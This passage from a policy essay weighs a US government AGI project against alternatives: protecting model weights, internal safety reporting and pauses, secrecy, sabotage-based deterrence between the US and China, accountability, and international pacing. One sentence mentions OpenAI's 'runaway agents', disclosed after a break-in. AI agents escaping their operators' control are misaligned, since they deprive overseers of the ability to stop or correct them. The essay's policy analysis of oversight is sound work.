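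No first-hand public source therefore shows that China has the weights of a leading American model. The scale of the distillation is some evidence against it, since a company that had the weights would have little need to ask 16 million questions. But a Chinese intelligence agency might steal a model for its own use and never share it with Moonshot or DeepSeek. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Commission that Beijing treats hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, along with buying data from brokers and intercepting it in transit. A careful thief might leave no trace, and the House report has a classified annex, so the lack of public evidence is not very reassuring.

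### Guarding the companies instead

Several proposals would have the government help protect AI companies without owning them. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, an article for the legal journal Just Security, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who could use his existing powers without waiting for Congress.

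Trump has accepted part of the principle. His June memorandum directs agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports. Others have suggested more specific steps:

- The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres could agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government building, as the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends.
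- Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they have fixed their security, an idea that Wiblin thinks both parties might support.
- Companies could be made to run background checks and follow hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry, which Coxon favours.
- Agencies could share more of what they know about threats and impose costs on foreign companies that extract capabilities, two of the aims in the House Homeland Security Committee's report.

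*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) supports strict protection for such models, although Arnold has also written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. The two views are compatible because a company could guard a model's weights closely and still publish test results showing what the model can do.

These measures would supply most of what RAND thinks companies lack. They would slow research, but a rule requiring them of every American developer would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage. A government project would have an advantage mainly in the years before such a rule took effect, and, as estimated in the previous section, it would probably be working in rented buildings during those years.

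### What an end to competition could buy

The director of a single government project could pause to examine a worrying result without falling behind an American rival, and could use classified information about weapons to test the model. The government can also run such tests on models it does not own. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* notes that the agency in charge of nuclear warheads already tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

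Having the power to stop is of little use to a director who does not hear about the danger. Most of the organisational proposals in Hastings-Woodhouse's paper on a centralised project address this problem:

- *Regular reports.* Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, after each set increase in "effective compute" (computing adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance.
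- *Urgent warnings.* An emergency channel would follow the example of the government's CRITIC system for intelligence alerts, which in its first year cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
- *Dissent.* An employee with a safety concern could have a representative argue the case, so as to stay anonymous, and somebody would have to resolve it.
- *Pauses.* Either the leaders or the technical staff could call an emergency halt. At set checkpoints, the developers would have to show that it was safe to go on.
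- *A board.* Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse the training of a new model or an increase in a model's permissions.
- *Separate risk estimates.* A team with no part in managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project reported at those intervals while raising its effective compute a thousandfold, it would produce about ten reports under the first rule and about four under the second. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the threshold for reporting an ability to be well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders have time to think.

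She developed the proposals partly from interviews with experts, and nobody has tried them on an AGI project. They also depend on leaders who want to hear bad news. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. NASA had no American competitor in crewed spaceflight, but it was under pressure to keep to its schedule, and managers went ahead. The shuttle broke up, and all seven people on board died. An AGI project would probably be under more pressure, because the usual reason for starting one is to beat China.

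### What secrecy could cost

The public knows about OpenAI's runaway agents because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and OpenAI let outsiders publish what they found. A classified project would keep the records of such an incident secret, and staff who spoke about them could be prosecuted. Other developers would not learn which safeguards had failed.

The government's recent treatment of its own AI testers is not encouraging. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the government's testing center, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. This closeness makes it easier for political appointees to suppress an awkward result,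 though some people think it could also bring the testers more influence and money.

When the government took Anthropic's frontier models offline, it showed that it can stop a model without owning it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) afterwards called for an option between inaction and a complete shutdown.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) outlines a possible system in which federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon inspectors work in weapons factories. Outsiders would then be present before an accident, and the companies would still be free to publish what they learned.

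The administration's approach is voluntary. On 3 December its AI task force met the companies that had signed the September accord, and the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. If the auditors have real access, they could discover problems that a government project's secrecy would hide. Without that access, the case for compulsory examiners will be stronger, but that will not justify public ownership.

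### How rivals might respond

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the United States should not attempt a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission on AI, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. *The problem with a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) summarises their fear that a race for superintelligence could lead to dangerous conflict between the great powers, much as the nuclear arms race threatened to.

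The argument depends on what Beijing, which would know about the project, would do in the months before it succeeded. If Chinese leaders thought that success would give Washington permanent superiority, they would see waiting as surrender. They could corrupt the project's software, cut its electricity or, in the worst case, fire missiles at its data centres. An American president would have the same reasons to act against a Chinese project.

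Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed using this threat to keep the peace, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Neither side would make a bid for dominance in AI, because each would know that doing so would provoke sabotage. The name alludes to the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could always retaliate.

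Critics doubt that the new version would work as well, because progress in AI is harder to see than a nuclear missile launch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the arrangement is stable only if each side can observe and disrupt the other's projects. Each side can probably do both while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. Both would become harder if developers needed fewer chips, or if most of the progress came from AI systems doing research inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

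The deterrent also conflicts with good security. Barnett and Scher point out that each project would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from taking the model but open enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage it. That suggests SL3 or perhaps SL4 on RAND's security scale. Reaching SL5 would protect a government's model weights but weaken the deterrent.

The threat may not be believable either. A state would take a grave risk by bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons to stop a computer program whose abilities no outsider has measured. A cyberattack is less dangerous, but it might delay the work by only a few weeks, and the attacker would have to keep repeating it. Defenders of the idea can reply that deterrence does not require certainty, that a few weeks matter when the lead is a few months, and that states would try sabotage even without a doctrine.

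Leaving AI to companies might not calm Beijing. American forces used Claude to plan strikes on Iran, so Chinese officials have little reason to treat a private laboratory as harmless. A declared government crash programme would remove doubt about American intentions, but it would also give China a single body to negotiate with. Nobody has evidence from a comparable case, and the following table records only how Barnett and Scher judged the risks of four possible courses of action.

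| Course | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Their institute thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction and favours a halt, which helps to explain the first row. Comparing the second and third rows shows that they expect a national project to reduce misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but to increase the chances of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime. They do not expect it to improve control over the AI itself, presumably because a race against China would use up the time saved by ending competition at home.

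### Who would command it

The president would command a government project, directly or through a director he could dismiss. Nobody now has that much control over frontier AI. When the Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions, Anthropic refused and took the matter to court. In a government project, the managers would be public officials, and an order would probably have ended the dispute.

Accountability matters more for AGI than for an ordinary weapon. A leader who wants to abuse power normally needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse or talk to the press. He would need far fewer people if an AI system could do the work of analysts, hackers and administrators. In *Locked Down*, Leicht considers growing state control of frontier AI inevitable, but warns against leaving that control to the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".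 He wants security measures that also distribute some of the power.

Companies can concentrate power too, and voters cannot remove their chief executives, though these executives do not command armed forces. The Institute for Progress describes how automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those everyone else can buy. The company might then gain large advantages in cyber operations or persuasion, though the institute calls this risk speculative.

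Congress has the best tools for overseeing a classified project, because it supplies the money and its members can receive classified information. But the Pentagon can limit reports on its most sensitive programmes to a few senior members of the relevant committees, who may have nobody with clearance to explain the technical details. They would know how much an AGI project cost but might not know what its model could do. Congress could address this by hiring its own cleared experts and releasing each year's money only after those experts had seen the model's test results.

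Courts can act only when somebody sues, and people cannot sue over harm from a secret system if they do not know it harmed them. Those who do sue may be denied the evidence they need. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government said that releasing it would expose secrets, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report without showing it to a judge. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret. The government could make the same claim to hide a safety failure in an AGI project.

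Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can look at classified work. But the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, as long as he tells Congress, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once. A president might also replace members of the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes if they voted to stop a training run, because the Supreme Court has made it easier since 2020 for presidents to remove the heads of agencies.

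The unpublished framework for testing private models gives some idea of how open a government project would be. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed who had access to the framework and which models it covered among the things the public did not know. That framework applies to products that companies intend to sell, and officials would have far more reason to keep quiet about a secret project of their own.

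### One project or several

Some of these dangers come from having only one project, whoever runs it. In 2024 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concluded that Western countries should not merge their AGI efforts, mainly because a merger would concentrate too much power. Several projects of similar ability can check one another. If one claimed that its model was safe, or used it to spy on political opponents, experts elsewhere would have the knowledge and tools to test the claim or detect the spying.

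The usual argument for merging the companies' work into a single project is security, because a thief with five targets needs to succeed only once. If each of five companies had a 10 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one theft would be 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). For a single project with the same defences, it would be 10 per cent. But that project would hold the country's best methods as well as its best model, and foreign spies could devote all their effort to it. Whether merging helps depends on how much better the combined defences would be, which nobody can know in advance.

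A merger would end the race among American companies but could intensify the race with China. Without a merger, the companies could still get some of its benefits by sharing security methods and warnings while keeping their models separate. A system of hazard levels and independent examiners would work as well for five developers as for one. Several well-guarded projects under common rules look safer for accountability than a single project.

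### Slowing down instead

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This would differ from both a government project and an unrestrained race. They argued that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should build the option to control its speed.

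The Institute for Progress found that the letter gave little specific support for any of its three claims. It thought the first had good evidence, including a simple METR forecast that AI will perform more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. It was less sure that automation had begun to speed up progress in general, because Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration as of August. METR's later study of Anthropic has strengthened that part of the case. In the institute's view, the other two claims rest more on argument than on evidence, but are serious enough to justify preparing now.

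"Pacing" could mean policies ranging from a reporting rule to a ban, so the institute defined it more narrowly. Officials would identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds. The government would encourage a company that crossed a threshold to move chips and staff from that research into safety work or serving customers. The company could therefore earn money while it waited, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

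The institute also set five conditions for any measure taken in the meantime. It should:

- target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- be cheap, or useful anyway, if the feared risks never appear;
- not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

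In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose 23 measures that they think meet these conditions. One is to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, compared with the $10 million it gets now. The $84 million is less than a thousandth of the $122 billion a year that a project would cost if it took the same share of economic output as the Manhattan Project. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments may carry it out badly.

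Pacing would offer much of the extra testing time that a single project promises, with less concentration of power. Like a project, it fails if the weights are easy to steal. Coxon argued that Chinese spies could take American advances at any time, and an American pause would give China longer to use a stolen model. Barnett and Scher would go further than the employees and build the legal and technical means for a worldwide halt, which might last for decades.

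Any agreement with China would need a way to check that both sides were complying. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but a data centre serving customers may look much the same from outside as one running automated research. The institute therefore wants American agencies and companies to build a fully verifiable data centre, whose owner could prove to a distrustful foreign government what the chips were doing. It also suggests using the new dialogue with Beijing to prepare the checks before either side has agreed to slow down.
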